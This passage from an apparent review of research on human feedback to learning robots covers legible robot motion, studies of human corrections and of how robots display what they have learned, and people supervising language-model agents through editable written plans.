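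Interest in competing may also fade as the novelty wears off. A museum visitor who enjoys competing with a brother for 15 minutes may not want to compete over a vacuum cleaner for months. A person at the bottom of a leaderboard may give up sooner than someone who never sees a ranking. Average training time can hide this if the people at the top train for much longer.

Key presses are also a poor measure of effort or care. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which learners asked so many questions that some participants said they had to "turn their brain off". Such people may keep answering at the same rate while their answers get worse. An experimenter could check for this by occasionally showing the trainer an obviously bad action and recording whether the trainer objects. The learner could ignore these responses, because deliberate mistakes may have spoiled the training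 data in work by Knox and colleagues.

Finally, a better learner may lead people to train for longer, instead of the other way round. Watching a learner succeed is rewarding, and in Tetris a skilled learner also plays much longer games. In the car experiment, students gave advice more often in the extreme positions and speeds that the car reached once it had learned to swing high. To test whether a leaderboard itself keeps people training, an experimenter could show two groups recordings of the same learner improving at the same rate and give only one group a leaderboard. The trainers would have to believe that the learner was responding to them, as the trainers of the scripted dog did. If the group with the leaderboard still trained for longer, a better learner could not be the reason.

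## Movements that reveal the goal early

A mobile robot can show where it is going by the path it takes, without a graph or a screen. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to cross the living room to one of two neighbouring doors, one to the kitchen and the other to a bedroom where a child is asleep. If it drives straight at the kitchen door, its owner can't tell for the first few metres which door it will go through. If it first swings out to the kitchen side of the room, the owner can tell almost at once. If it swings out to the bedroom side, the owner has time to stop it.

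Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. The straight path is predictable because an observer who already knows the goal would expect it. The curved path is legible because an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, argue that moving in the expected way fails to make a robot's intentions clear whenever more than one goal fits the movement so far. They compare expected movement to the quick, habitual handwriting people use in their diaries, which anyone who knows them would expect, and clear movement to the more careful handwriting they use when somebody else has to read the page.

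### How an observer guesses the goal

The model behind legible motion assumes that people expect a robot to pursue its goal efficiently. The programmer defines efficiency with a cost C, which in the simplest case is path length. The most predictable path to a goal is then the one that minimizes C.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to work backwards from the movement. A goal becomes less probable as the path so far becomes a costlier way to reach it:

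P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + C\*(Q→G) − C\*(S→G)])

S is the start, Q is the robot's current position and G is a possible goal. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and C\* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The square brackets contain the extra cost of reaching G by the route the robot has begun, compared with the cheapest route from S. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The observer makes this calculation for every possible goal and scales the results so they add up to 1. An exact calculation would include every way the robot could finish its path, but the version in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) includes only the cheapest.

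In an invented example, the two doors are equally likely and each is at a cost of 5 from the start. The cost counts distance and adds a penalty for sharp turns. After a stretch that costs 2, the owner could calculate:

| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining cost to the kitchen | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Remaining cost to the bedroom | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Extra cost if the goal is the kitchen | 0 | 0.2 |
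| Extra cost if the goal is the bedroom | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| exp(−extra cost), kitchen | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| exp(−extra cost), bedroom | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the kitchen | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The exaggerated path raises the total cost of the trip from 5.0 to 5.2, but it makes the owner much more confident about the goal before the machine is halfway there.

The legibility score of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G\*, at each moment t:

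legibility = Σ f(t) × P(G\* | path up to t) ÷ Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning because every path to the kitchen door eventually makes the goal obvious. Suppose the probability the owner assigns to the kitchen at three points is 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95 on the direct path, and 0.77, 0.90 and 0.97 on the exaggerated one. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the direct path scores 0.71 and the exaggerated path 0.85. A planner can start with an efficient path and gradually adjust it to raise this score.

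The score does not penalise absurd paths. The cost of the path so far is the same for both doors, so it cancels out, and only the gap between the remaining costs matters. If the vacuum cleaner wandered so far off that the remaining cost was 8 to the kitchen and 10 to the bedroom, the formula would still give the kitchen a probability of 0.88. A real owner would probably think the machine was broken or going somewhere else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path can depart from the expected one. In its tests with novice users, exaggeration within the limit made the goal significantly easier to infer, but beyond the limit people found the motion confusing and became significantly less confident about the robot's intent.

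### Sixty people correct a robot arm

If people understand sooner where a robot is going, they might correct its mistakes sooner and more accurately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* with 60 people from a university community. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 trials as it tried to put coloured shapes into holes of the matching colour. They could take hold of the arm at any time and guide it. When they let go, the robot planned a new path to the nearest hole.

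The experiment had six conditions with ten people in each. The strong robot planned to succeed in 75% of trials and the weak robot in 25%. In half of the planned failures the robot aimed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes altogether. Each robot moved in one of three ways:

- predictable motion was short and efficient;
- legible motion revealed the intended hole early;
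- illegible motion first headed towards holes where the robot did not plan to go.

The researchers told people that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full bonus.

Wang and colleagues expected earlier corrections with legible motion, and fewer errors in judging whether the robot needed help. They found no evidence for either. The average first correction came at about the same point with legible and predictable motion:

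| | Weak robot, predictable | Weak robot, legible | Strong robot, predictable | Strong robot, legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until correction | 14.3 s | 14.8 s | 13.5 s | 13.6 s |
| Share of planned path remaining | 4.6% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 16.1% |

The robot's competence made more difference. People corrected the strong robot earlier than the weak one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and give it more time. People also stepped in when the strong robot's apparent goal was closer to the correct one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot from the strong robot and intervened at the first sign of trouble, but gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, in the virtual dog experiment, people criticised a good dog for a detour that they praised in a bad one.

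This difference was reported for legible and predictable motion but not for illegible motion. People may be able to hold a robot to a high standard only if they can tell what it is trying to do.

### Missed and unnecessary corrections

Competence also seemed to affect people's accuracy, again in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted. The published averages are:

| Rate | Weak robot | Strong robot | p |
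|---|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections: planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% | < 0.0001 |
| Unnecessary corrections: planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% | 0.017 |
| False omissions: uncorrected trials that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% | 0.022 |

On this evidence, people overlooked more of the weak robot's mistakes and interfered more with the strong robot's successes. But these rates are inconsistent with the number of corrections listed in the paper's appendix.

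Thirty people supervised the weak robot for 1,920 trials, which should have included 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. According to the table, they corrected about 1,278 failures and 10 successes, or roughly 1,290 trials, but the appendix lists 1,411 corrections. The strong robot had 480 planned failures and 1,440 planned successes, so the rates imply about 608 corrections, but the appendix lists 539.

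The counts fit much better if the labels for missed corrections and false omissions were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the weak robot's failures, or 59. That is 11.6% of the 509 trials they left uncorrected, close to the published 11.3%. With the strong robot, they would have missed 7.1% of 480 failures, or 34. That is 2.5% of the 1,381 uncorrected trials, close to the published 2.8%. The small gaps are unsurprising because an average of individual rates can differ from the pooled rate.

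The row for unnecessary corrections seems to have a similar problem. Its figures fit better as the share of corrections that were unnecessary, although the match is close only for the weak robot. If that reading is right, the counts imply that people corrected about 6% of planned successes with either robot.

If the labels were swapped, people missed a larger share of the strong robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues had originally predicted. This difference may have been temporary, since without the first eight trials the rates were 3.1% for the weak robot and 4.0% for the strong one (p = 0.51). The weak robot's uncorrected trials would have included more failures mainly because it planned to fail three times as often. Legible motion made no significant difference to any of these rates, whether or not the labels were swapped.

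### Effort and precision

Many algorithms that learn from corrections assume that people balance precision against physical effort. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the force people applied during a correction with how close the gripper ended up to the correct position and angle. More forceful corrections were slightly more precise. With the weak robot, the correlation was 0.18 for predictable motion and 0.01 for legible motion (p = 0.0075 for the difference). The researchers advise designers to consider predictable motion for a weak robot if they want people to put more effort and precision into their corrections.

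The evidence for this advice is weak. A correlation of 0.18 explains only about 3% of the variation between corrections. The appendix also lists eleven such comparisons, and p = 0.0075 would not pass the paper's adjustment for multiple tests if that adjustment covered all eleven. A weaker correlation shows only that effort was a poorer guide to which corrections were precise, not that the corrections were less precise.

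### Why legible motion may have made no difference

The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Across both robots, twenty people saw each type of motion. A comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the small groups may have hidden an effect.

The timing analysis treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person supplied about 32 of them. If two corrections by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the full set would carry about as much information as 187 independent corrections. Treating them as independent makes a significant difference too easy to find, so it cannot explain why legible motion produced none. It casts more doubt on the effect of competence. In the group that saw the strong robot move legibly, people corrected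 211 trials, although the robot had planned to fail in only 160, so at least 51 corrections were unnecessary. A single person who corrected every trial would account for 48 of these, and could also have made the group's corrections look early.

The task gave people little reason to use an early signal, because they could wait until the arm was nearly above the hole and still save the trial. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed data from 120 people doing this task, who made 3,585 corrections. Only 876 of these came in the first 90% of the planned path, according to Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. So about three quarters came in the last tenth, when even predictable motion makes the destination obvious. Legible motion would be more likely to help where waiting does harm.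 The owner of the vacuum cleaner, for example, has to act before it wakes the child.

Legible motion also could not reveal half of the failures, those in which the robot planned to put the shape down just beside the correct hole. A wide swing towards that spot would point to roughly the right place and might even reassure people. A wide swing would show the mistake early when the robot aimed for a red hole with a blue shape, so comparing motion types only in the trials with a wrong colour would be a fairer test.

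The researchers measured when and how accurately people corrected the robot. They could not measure whether those corrections would have taught it more, because the robot followed a fixed plan that the corrections did not change.

The paper cites three earlier works for the claim that legible motion "can elicit more informative feedback". Their titles refer to active preference-based learning, active uncertainty reduction and active probing of human behaviour, but none mentions legibility. A learner that chooses a movement in order to learn from the person's response does not necessarily show its goal. For example, the vacuum cleaner might drive unusually fast to find out which of two speeds the owner prefers, but this would not reveal which door it was heading for.

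The evidence that legible motion helps is better for people who work alongside a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found signs that it makes physical collaboration more fluent. But a collaborator needs to know the robot's goal to plan their next move, whereas a supervisor may only need to know whether the robot is about to make a mistake.

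### From corrections to reward

It is also unclear how far results about corrections apply to human reward. A late correction can still put the shape in the right hole, but a late button press may train the wrong action, as when TAMER applies the punishment for hitting the water bowl to a turn towards the crumbs. Understanding the learner's goal early could therefore matter more for people giving reward than it did for people correcting Wang and colleagues' robot.

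But legible motion, unlike an arrow on the owner's phone, is part of the behaviour that the owner rewards or punishes. The owner may punish a wide swing as a waste of time. TAMER would then predict less reward for swinging wide, and the owner would gradually train the machine to stop showing its goal. If the owner instead rewards the swing because it is clear, the machine may learn to swing wide even when this doesn't make its goal clearer. A designer could avoid both outcomes by using the reward to train only the choice of door and leaving the shape of the path to a separate planner.

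A learner can reveal its goal early only if it has a goal and a list of alternatives to distinguish it from. A basic TAMER learner compares predicted rewards for its possible next actions, so it has no destination to reveal. Early in training, even a learner that plans ahead may switch goals halfway across the room, and its initial turn towards the kitchen would then mislead the owner.

### Learning that allows for clarity

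A designer can change how the robot interprets the person's response instead of how it moves. In legibility-aware learning, the algorithm takes into account how clearly the motion showed the robot's goal when it interprets a correction or the lack of one.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner doesn't know whether its owner wants the kitchen or the bedroom cleaned and considers them equally likely. It sets off for the kitchen. The owner intervenes if they think it is going to the wrong room and otherwise does nothing. If it takes the direct path, the owner has a 60% chance of correctly guessing which room it is heading for.

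1. If the owner wants the kitchen cleaned, they do nothing 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, they think the machine is going to the bedroom and stop it.
2. If the owner wants the bedroom cleaned, they stop the machine 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, they mistakenly think it is going to the bedroom and let it continue.
3. So if the owner does nothing, the probability that they want the kitchen cleaned rises from 50% to 60%. If they stop the machine, it falls to 40%.

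On the exaggerated path, where the owner reads the goal correctly 77% of the time, the same silence raises the probability to 77% and the same correction lowers it to 23%. A learner that ignored how clear its movement was might treat either response as conclusive, whichever path it took. Legible motion and legibility-aware learning can therefore work together, because a clear movement makes the response more informative and the algorithm gives that response more weight.

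This calculation assumes that the owner judges the goal only once. But the owner watches until the machine reaches the door and becomes more certain along the way, so the learner also has to consider when the owner stepped in. Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that does this with recorded corrections. For each position where the person might want the shape to go, the model calculates seven features of the robot's movement at every moment, including its legibility. A neural network then estimates when somebody with that goal would have intervened. The goals that best explain when the person actually intervened become more probable.

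The researchers combined this estimate with where the person grabbed the gripper and the direction of their first push. For corrections in the first 90% of the path, the combination identified the goal better than either source alone. When they also included later corrections, adding timing made the result worse. By then, people usually grabbed the gripper close to the correct hole, so its position was already a good guide.

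It is unclear whether legibility contributed much to this. The researchers removed one feature at a time and tested how well the network still predicted corrections. They single out four features whose removal made the predictions worse at some stage of the path, and legibility is not among them. But one of the four measures how directly the robot is moving towards the goal. This overlaps with legibility, so the network may have obtained much of the same information from that feature when legibility was removed.

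Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 earlier corrections to learn what people valued in the robot's movements, again with legibility among the inputs. Their most successful model of the period before a correction assumed that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour fell steadily until they stepped in. It predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. A model in which the person's opinion first rose and then fell did less well. Steady decline is still a doubtful assumption when the path is ambiguous, because the owner may see nothing wrong until the robot turns towards the bedroom and may then object at once. A version that took legibility into account could give little weight to the part of the path before the goal became clear.

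Wang and Fitzgerald compared the new method with an adaptation of MILE, an earlier method that models what the person expects the robot to do. MILE assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the behaviour they want is better than the behaviour they expect by more than some threshold. If the expected behaviour depended on how clearly the robot had moved, MILE could allow for a person who had misread the robot. The tests in both 2026 papers used recordings, so they do not show whether a robot with such a model would learn faster or need fewer corrections.

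A learner that treats silence as approval must also account for how often its plans are wrong. With the exaggerated path and the simple assumptions above, if 75% of the robot's plans are right to begin with, silence makes a plan 91% likely to be right. If only 25% are right, silence raises the likelihood to just 53%. Wang and colleagues advise algorithm designers to be more cautious about the lack of a correction when the robot is highly competent. This follows from their published false omission rates, 7.1% with the strong robot and 4.1% with the weak one. If those labels were swapped, the true rates were 2.8% with the strong robot and 11.3% with the weak one, and designers should be more cautious with the weak robot.

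## Showing what has been learned so far

A learner's intention is what it will do next in its current situation, while its knowledge covers what it would do in other situations. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns early towards the kitchen shows its owner where this trip will end, but not whether it would stay off the wet carpet in the hall.

An owner who can see the machine's intended action can stop a bad move, but to choose the next lesson they need to know where it would go wrong. Suppose it would clean four of five rooms properly, and the owner has time to teach it one. If they choose at random, there is an 80% chance they will pick a room it can already clean. A map with the fifth room marked would show them which one to teach.

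Showing what has been learned matters most when the person decides what to teach, as in a demonstration. Someone who gives reward mostly has to judge whatever the learner does, although they could choose where it starts, for example by carrying a robot into the hall. The main experiments on showing knowledge used demonstrations and questions, so their results may not apply to teaching by reward.

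### Asking about the gaps

A learner can reveal a gap in its knowledge by asking about it. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, tried this with Simon, a humanoid robot with ears that light up. People taught Simon the names of patterns made from two paper shapes, such as "snowman", a small circle above a large one. The 24 shapes differed in colour, form and size, and could make 552 patterns. The teacher laid out a pattern and either told Simon whether it was a snowman or asked Simon if it was.

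Simon kept a list of the rules that best fitted the examples so far and asked about a pattern on which those rules disagreed. This method is called query by committee. Suppose the robot is learning "red" from single shapes, and the first example is a small red circle. Seven rules fit: red, small, circle, any two of these, or all three. Each rule votes on whether a new shape would count. All seven reject a large green square, so the robot would learn nothing by asking about it. Three accept a small green circle and four reject it, the closest seven votes can come to a tie. If the teacher says it does not count, those three rules drop out.

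Simon asked questions with gestures. It pointed at the shape to replace, looked at the group of shapes with the right size and form, and lit its ears in the right colour. It nodded, shook its head or shrugged when the teacher tested it.

In a pilot study, two of the nine participants taught a version of Simon that did not ask questions or shrug. The other seven saw the gestures, which the researchers had not explained, and only two of them worked out what Simon was asking. Other interpretations included that red ears meant Simon was angry.

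| | People | Accuracy of learned patterns | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 93.8% | 20 min |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 79.5% | 25 min |
| Misread the questions | 5 | 70.8% | 32 min |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers also grouped people by whether they had understood the gestures, so the top row may contain the more attentive teachers. The bottom row is still a useful warning, because about 30% of the examples from people who misread Simon taught it nothing new, compared with 16% from people who saw no questions. Chao and colleagues suggest that the gestures made people think Simon was keeping track of the examples, so they stopped doing so themselves.

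A robot's questions show the teacher what it hasn't learned, but they also take away the teacher's choice of what to teach next. Both people who understood Simon's questions wanted a more active part in the teaching. One followed the robot's requests and taught all four patterns perfectly, but he distrusted it when it stopped asking and added examples of his own to be safe. The other thought that changing one shape at a time was inefficient. He felt an urge to "disobey" and sometimes gave in out of "pity". But the people who saw no questions wished that Simon would ask some, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

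### Guessing the teacher's next move

The teacher can stay in charge if the robot shows what it has learned while the teacher demonstrates. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had people teach a robot to sort objects into three bins. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the robot indicated the bin where it expected the object to go. It was predicting the teacher's next action rather than announcing its own. Because the teacher chooses the object, every demonstration also tests what the robot would do with it.

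The robot gives each possible sorting rule a probability and combines these probabilities to work out how likely each bin is. It indicates the most likely bin, moving faster when it is more confident. After the teacher places the object, the robot raises the probability of the rules that predicted the placement.

In an invented example, the robot assigns an 80% probability to the rule that an object belongs in the nearest bin and 20% to the rule that it belongs in the bin with the same shape. It assumes that a teacher following either rule picks the right bin 90% of the time and each of the other two bins 5% of the time. The teacher picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the same shape as bin 3.

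1. The probability of bin 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, so the robot turns to bin 1 at 73% of full speed.
2. The teacher sees the mistake and puts the object in bin 3.
3. The nearest-bin rule gave this placement a probability of 0.05 and the shape rule gave it 0.9. The updated probability of the nearest-bin rule is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.18), or 18%.

In the online experiment, objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin and objects on an outer ring in the bin with the same shape. Eighty-seven people each taught a virtual learner without feedback and then with it. The effect of feedback on what the learner finally learned depended on where it started:

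- A learner biased towards the nearest bin did significantly better with feedback, as its teachers chose more objects from the outer ring.
- A learner with no initial bias did about equally well either way.
- A learner that could not perceive shape did significantly worse with feedback.

The last group of teachers gave more examples because they could see that the learner was failing and kept trying to teach it a rule it could not learn. The learner would have treated the extra examples as exceptions to the nearest-bin rule, which may have damaged the one rule it could learn. These teachers and those of the unbiased learner gained a more accurate idea of how well their learner understood the outer ring, but neither learner learned better as a result.

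The condition without feedback always came first, so that people could not carry over what they had learned from the feedback. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement, though a general benefit from practice should also have helped the unbiased learner, unless that learner was already near its best. The statistical test of performance also has 1,925 degrees of freedom, far too many for 87 people, so Huang and colleagues seem to have counted every teaching step as a separate observation.

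They then repeated the experiment with a physical robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted for the object. All 17 students taught the biased learner. Nine realised that the robot was looking at its predicted bin. These nine chose more objects from the outer ring, and their learners improved with feedback (p = 0.01). The other eight thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and showed neither change. Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds.

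### Questions that also show the answer so far

Simon chose its questions for what the answers would teach it, and such questions can mislead the person who answers them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It shows two movements and asks which is better. One stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other stays high and leaves them scattered. The robot will learn about height from the answer, but the person will probably conclude that it hasn't learned to stack.

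Their method estimates what the person will infer from a question. It describes the robot's knowledge by a list z, which gives the average and the spread of each feature in the movements the robot would now make. It describes a question Q in the same way, using the movements shown. The model assumes that people expect the two lists to match:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and spreads in the question, and the double bars are the distance between the lists. Suppose the robot would put every dish on the stack (average distance 0, spread 0) and carry it at an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. The misleading question shows two movements, one with distance 0 and height 0.2 and the other with distance 1 and height 0.8. Its heights match the robot's knowledge, but its distances have an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The squared difference is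 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. If both movements stacked the dishes, the difference would be 0 and the score 1, and the robot would still learn from the answer which height is preferred.

The robot scores each possible question by adding the information it expects from the answer to the probability that the person, after seeing the last few questions, will correctly infer what it has learned. As the robot learns the person's preferences, further answers give it less new information, so it gradually shifts to questions that show what it has learned. Showing knowledge can't be the only aim, because simulated robots that chose questions purely for this purpose learned about as slowly as robots that asked at random.

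In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen only to show what the robot had learned, and could tell which preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001). Ten people then taught a real robot arm with the combined method and with purely informative questions. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing, but rated the final behaviour about the same (p = 0.233), although a test with ten people could miss a moderate difference. In simulations with 100 users, learning was about as fast with either method.

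Another experiment showed the practical benefit. Ten new people answered the robot's questions and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The robot usually needed two to four questions to learn how to stack the dishes. People stopped after about six with the combined method, but with informative questions they answered all twelve and never decided it was ready. In a separate task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed that it hadn't learned this with the combined method, but not with informative questions.

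So with the display, people had to answer about half as many questions, but the robot learned no better. A simpler display might have done the same. The robot could have asked purely informative questions and, after every few, performed the movement it currently rated highest, but Habibian and colleagues did not test this. Their questions also leave some mistakes uncorrected. When the robot is confidently wrong, both movements it offers might stack the dishes in the wrong cupboard, and the person can see the mistake but can't correct it by choosing either one.

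### Screens, sounds and wristbands

Researchers have tried many other ways to show what a robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues' review of robot communication covers screens, augmented reality, lights, projected images, movement, speech, sounds and touch. Augmented reality overlays images on the user's view of the room. When Diehl and colleagues (2020) compared it with a screen, people were equally good at telling correct movements from faulty ones with either, but they preferred augmented reality. Struckmeier and colleagues (2019) found that people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short spoken explanations than after long ones.

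A picture can show a whole planned movement. A buzz can only signal that something needs attention, but a person will notice it while looking elsewhere. Mullen and colleagues (2021) used augmented reality to show what a robot arm had learned and a vibrating wristband to signal when it was unsure. The human-robot team performed better with both than with either alone.

The review groups the outcomes into better teaching, more trust and mutual adaptation, in which the person and the robot adjust to each other. For example, Sena and Howard (2020) found that telling people when, where and how to demonstrate reduced their mental effort and focused their teaching. The results on trust are harder to interpret, because researchers have measured it in different ways, often with questionnaires after the session, and because more trust is a benefit only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

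### Updates the teacher cannot see

People teaching a child expect to see the lesson take effect while they teach. Robots often learn on another schedule. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how closely a robot's learning follows its teaching:

| Coupling | When the robot updates | With the vacuum cleaner |
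|---|---|---|
| None | Never | It reacts to corrections but always follows its factory program |
| Singular | Once, after the teaching ends | It stores the day's lessons and retrains at night |
| Iterative | After each part of the session | It updates when it finishes a room |
| Step | Continuously | It adjusts after every move |

Hybrid systems combine several of these schedules. The researchers place each system on the scale twice, once by when it updates and once by when the teacher could first notice an update.

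The two can differ in either direction. TAMER is close to the bottom of the table because it updates after every press, but at the edge of the rug the owner saw a change only after the third press.

In the opposite case, the teacher sees signs of learning when there is none. Dallas and colleagues describe experiments by Nagai and colleagues (2008), Vollmer and colleagues (2014) and Schrage-Prent and colleagues (2024) in which scripted behaviour, gaze and responsiveness made robots look as if they were learning. People changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to suit the robots, although the robots learned nothing from the teaching. Designers can easily program a robot's gaze to follow the teacher's hand separately from its learning algorithm. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner that nodded at every correction might go on teaching it for weeks, even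 if it discarded them all.

People's effort is not always wasted when a robot appears to learn before it does. Hou and colleagues (2023) collected demonstrations for a robot that would learn only afterwards. In one condition, the robot changed position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it was already learning. People in that condition cared more about giving varied examples, and the robot performed better. The new positions may have made the examples more varied whatever people believed. But a robot that stores demonstrations can still benefit from the extra care when it learns from them later, unlike a robot that never learns.

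Dallas and colleagues also conclude that robots that learn only once, after the teaching, tend to receive repetitive examples and perform worse. The evidence for this is limited. They selected 20 of the 195 papers in one survey's reference list and did not attempt a systematic review. Some of the comparisons also changed more than when the robot learned. In one, the researchers added preference questions to a set of demonstrations, which gave the robot a different kind of information as well as more frequent updates.

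A designer can reduce the gap by tying each signal to a real event in the algorithm. The vacuum cleaner could blink when it stores a correction and play a sound only when its preferred action in that spot has changed. In the rug example, the owner would see a blink after each of the first two presses and hear the sound after the third.

### Training the trainer

A designer can also leave the robot as it is and instruct the person, most simply by explaining the display. In both the Simon study and the experiment with the head-turning robot, the researchers deliberately left people to work out the signals, and many failed. Neither study shows how well the signals would work after a one-sentence explanation.

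Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, went further and taught people how to give reward. Their participants saw a robot arm's position and its next movement on a screen, and set a reward with a slider. The robot learned from eight such rewards. For the task of reaching a target point, the ideal reward was

reward = −0.01 × (distance from target² + length of movement²)

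with both lengths in millimetres. A movement of 40 mm that starts 30 mm from the target therefore earns −0.01 × (900 + 1,600) = −25, whether the arm moves towards the target or away from it.

Few people would guess this rule. It works because the learner adds up future rewards and so learns that moving closer reduces later penalties. A TAMER learner, which uses only the immediate reward, would stay still. The training therefore teaches people to give the feedback the algorithm needs, whereas TAMER and COACH are meant to work with the feedback people naturally give.

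Ten people practised with a second slider that showed the ideal reward. The exercises began with simple comparisons and ended with random movements. Ten others did the same exercises without the second slider. Everyone gave rewards for two tasks before and after the practice, but practised only on the first. The changes in the guided group were:

| | Practised task: reach a point | New task: reach a line |
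|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards people gave | 83% lower | 64% lower (p < 0.001) |
| Error in the robot's path | 89% lower (p = 0.013) | 70% lower (p = 0.27) |

The unguided group did not improve significantly on either task. The abstract presents the 70% as an improvement in the robot's learning, but it could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same total reward in the line task, which would make the robot's path a poor measure of the teaching.

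The p value for the 83% reduction is about 10⁻¹³, which is too small to come from a Wilcoxon test on ten people. The researchers probably treated each of the 80 rewards as a separate data point, but the reduction is so large that the guidance very likely helped.

The new task was also similar to the old one. Its reward had the same form but used the distance to a line instead of a point. Someone who has learned this formula may be no better at rewarding a robot vacuum cleaner. The participants also did not have to decide what to teach next, because the researchers had chosen the movements.

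## Written plans and visible reasoning from language-model agents

A robot that swings wide or turns its head leaves people to work out what the movement means. An agent built on a language model, a program trained to produce text, can put its intentions into words. Such agents search websites, fill in forms and run code, and many of them display a written plan before they start. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe one way of arranging this:

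1. The person types a request, such as buying a charger for a laptop.
2. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question.
3. The agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
4. The person edits the steps or types a message asking for changes. Somebody who knows that only the manufacturer sells the charger can correct a plan to look for it on Amazon.
5. The agent waits until the person accepts the plan.
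6. The agent carries out the steps. The person can interrupt or take over the browser at any time, and the agent asks for approval before an action it cannot undo, such as a payment.

Most people who use these systems supervise an agent rather than train it in real time. Their edits change the plan for one task but not the model's policy, although Magentic-UI users can save a plan and reuse it. Studies of these systems therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether a learner should show its intentions. They can show whether people notice a mistake in a written plan, which a trainer would have to do before giving useful feedback on it.

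### What people do with an editable plan

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a document editor for scientific researchers. The user can assign each step to the agent or keep it, run the steps one at a time, correct the output and then revise the rest of the plan. Sixteen researchers who tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat (p = 0.005), but their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. They passively read output for about a third of the session with Cocoa and more than half of the session with chat.

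Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and left the rest, about two thirds, as the agent had written them, perhaps because the steps were good or because people did not examine them closely. The experiment measured people's activity and opinions but did not independently measure whether their results were better. When seven of the participants used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that needed judgement.

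Mozannar and colleagues did measure task success, but with simulated users. On 162 test questions that required web searches and work with files, their agent succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% of the time with help from a second language model, which played the user and had a human-written plan for each question. This simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied an answer if the agent failed to produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Most of the 21.6-percentage-point gain could therefore have come from these answers rather than from better plans.

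### Plausible plans that contain mistakes

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested what happens when real people can change a plan. In it, 248 people supervised an assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old language model at the time. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A second could control the execution by approving each action, commenting on it or replacing it. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

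All participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers also rated each plan from 1 to 5. The trust figures below combine the two groups that could not edit the plans, because both groups judged the same ones.

| Task | Quality of original plan | Trusted it | Correct result with no control | Plan editing only | Execution control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
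| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3 | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

On average, people trusted the three flawed plans as often as the three good ones, 87% of the time. Being able to edit the plans did not help people tell good plans from flawed ones.

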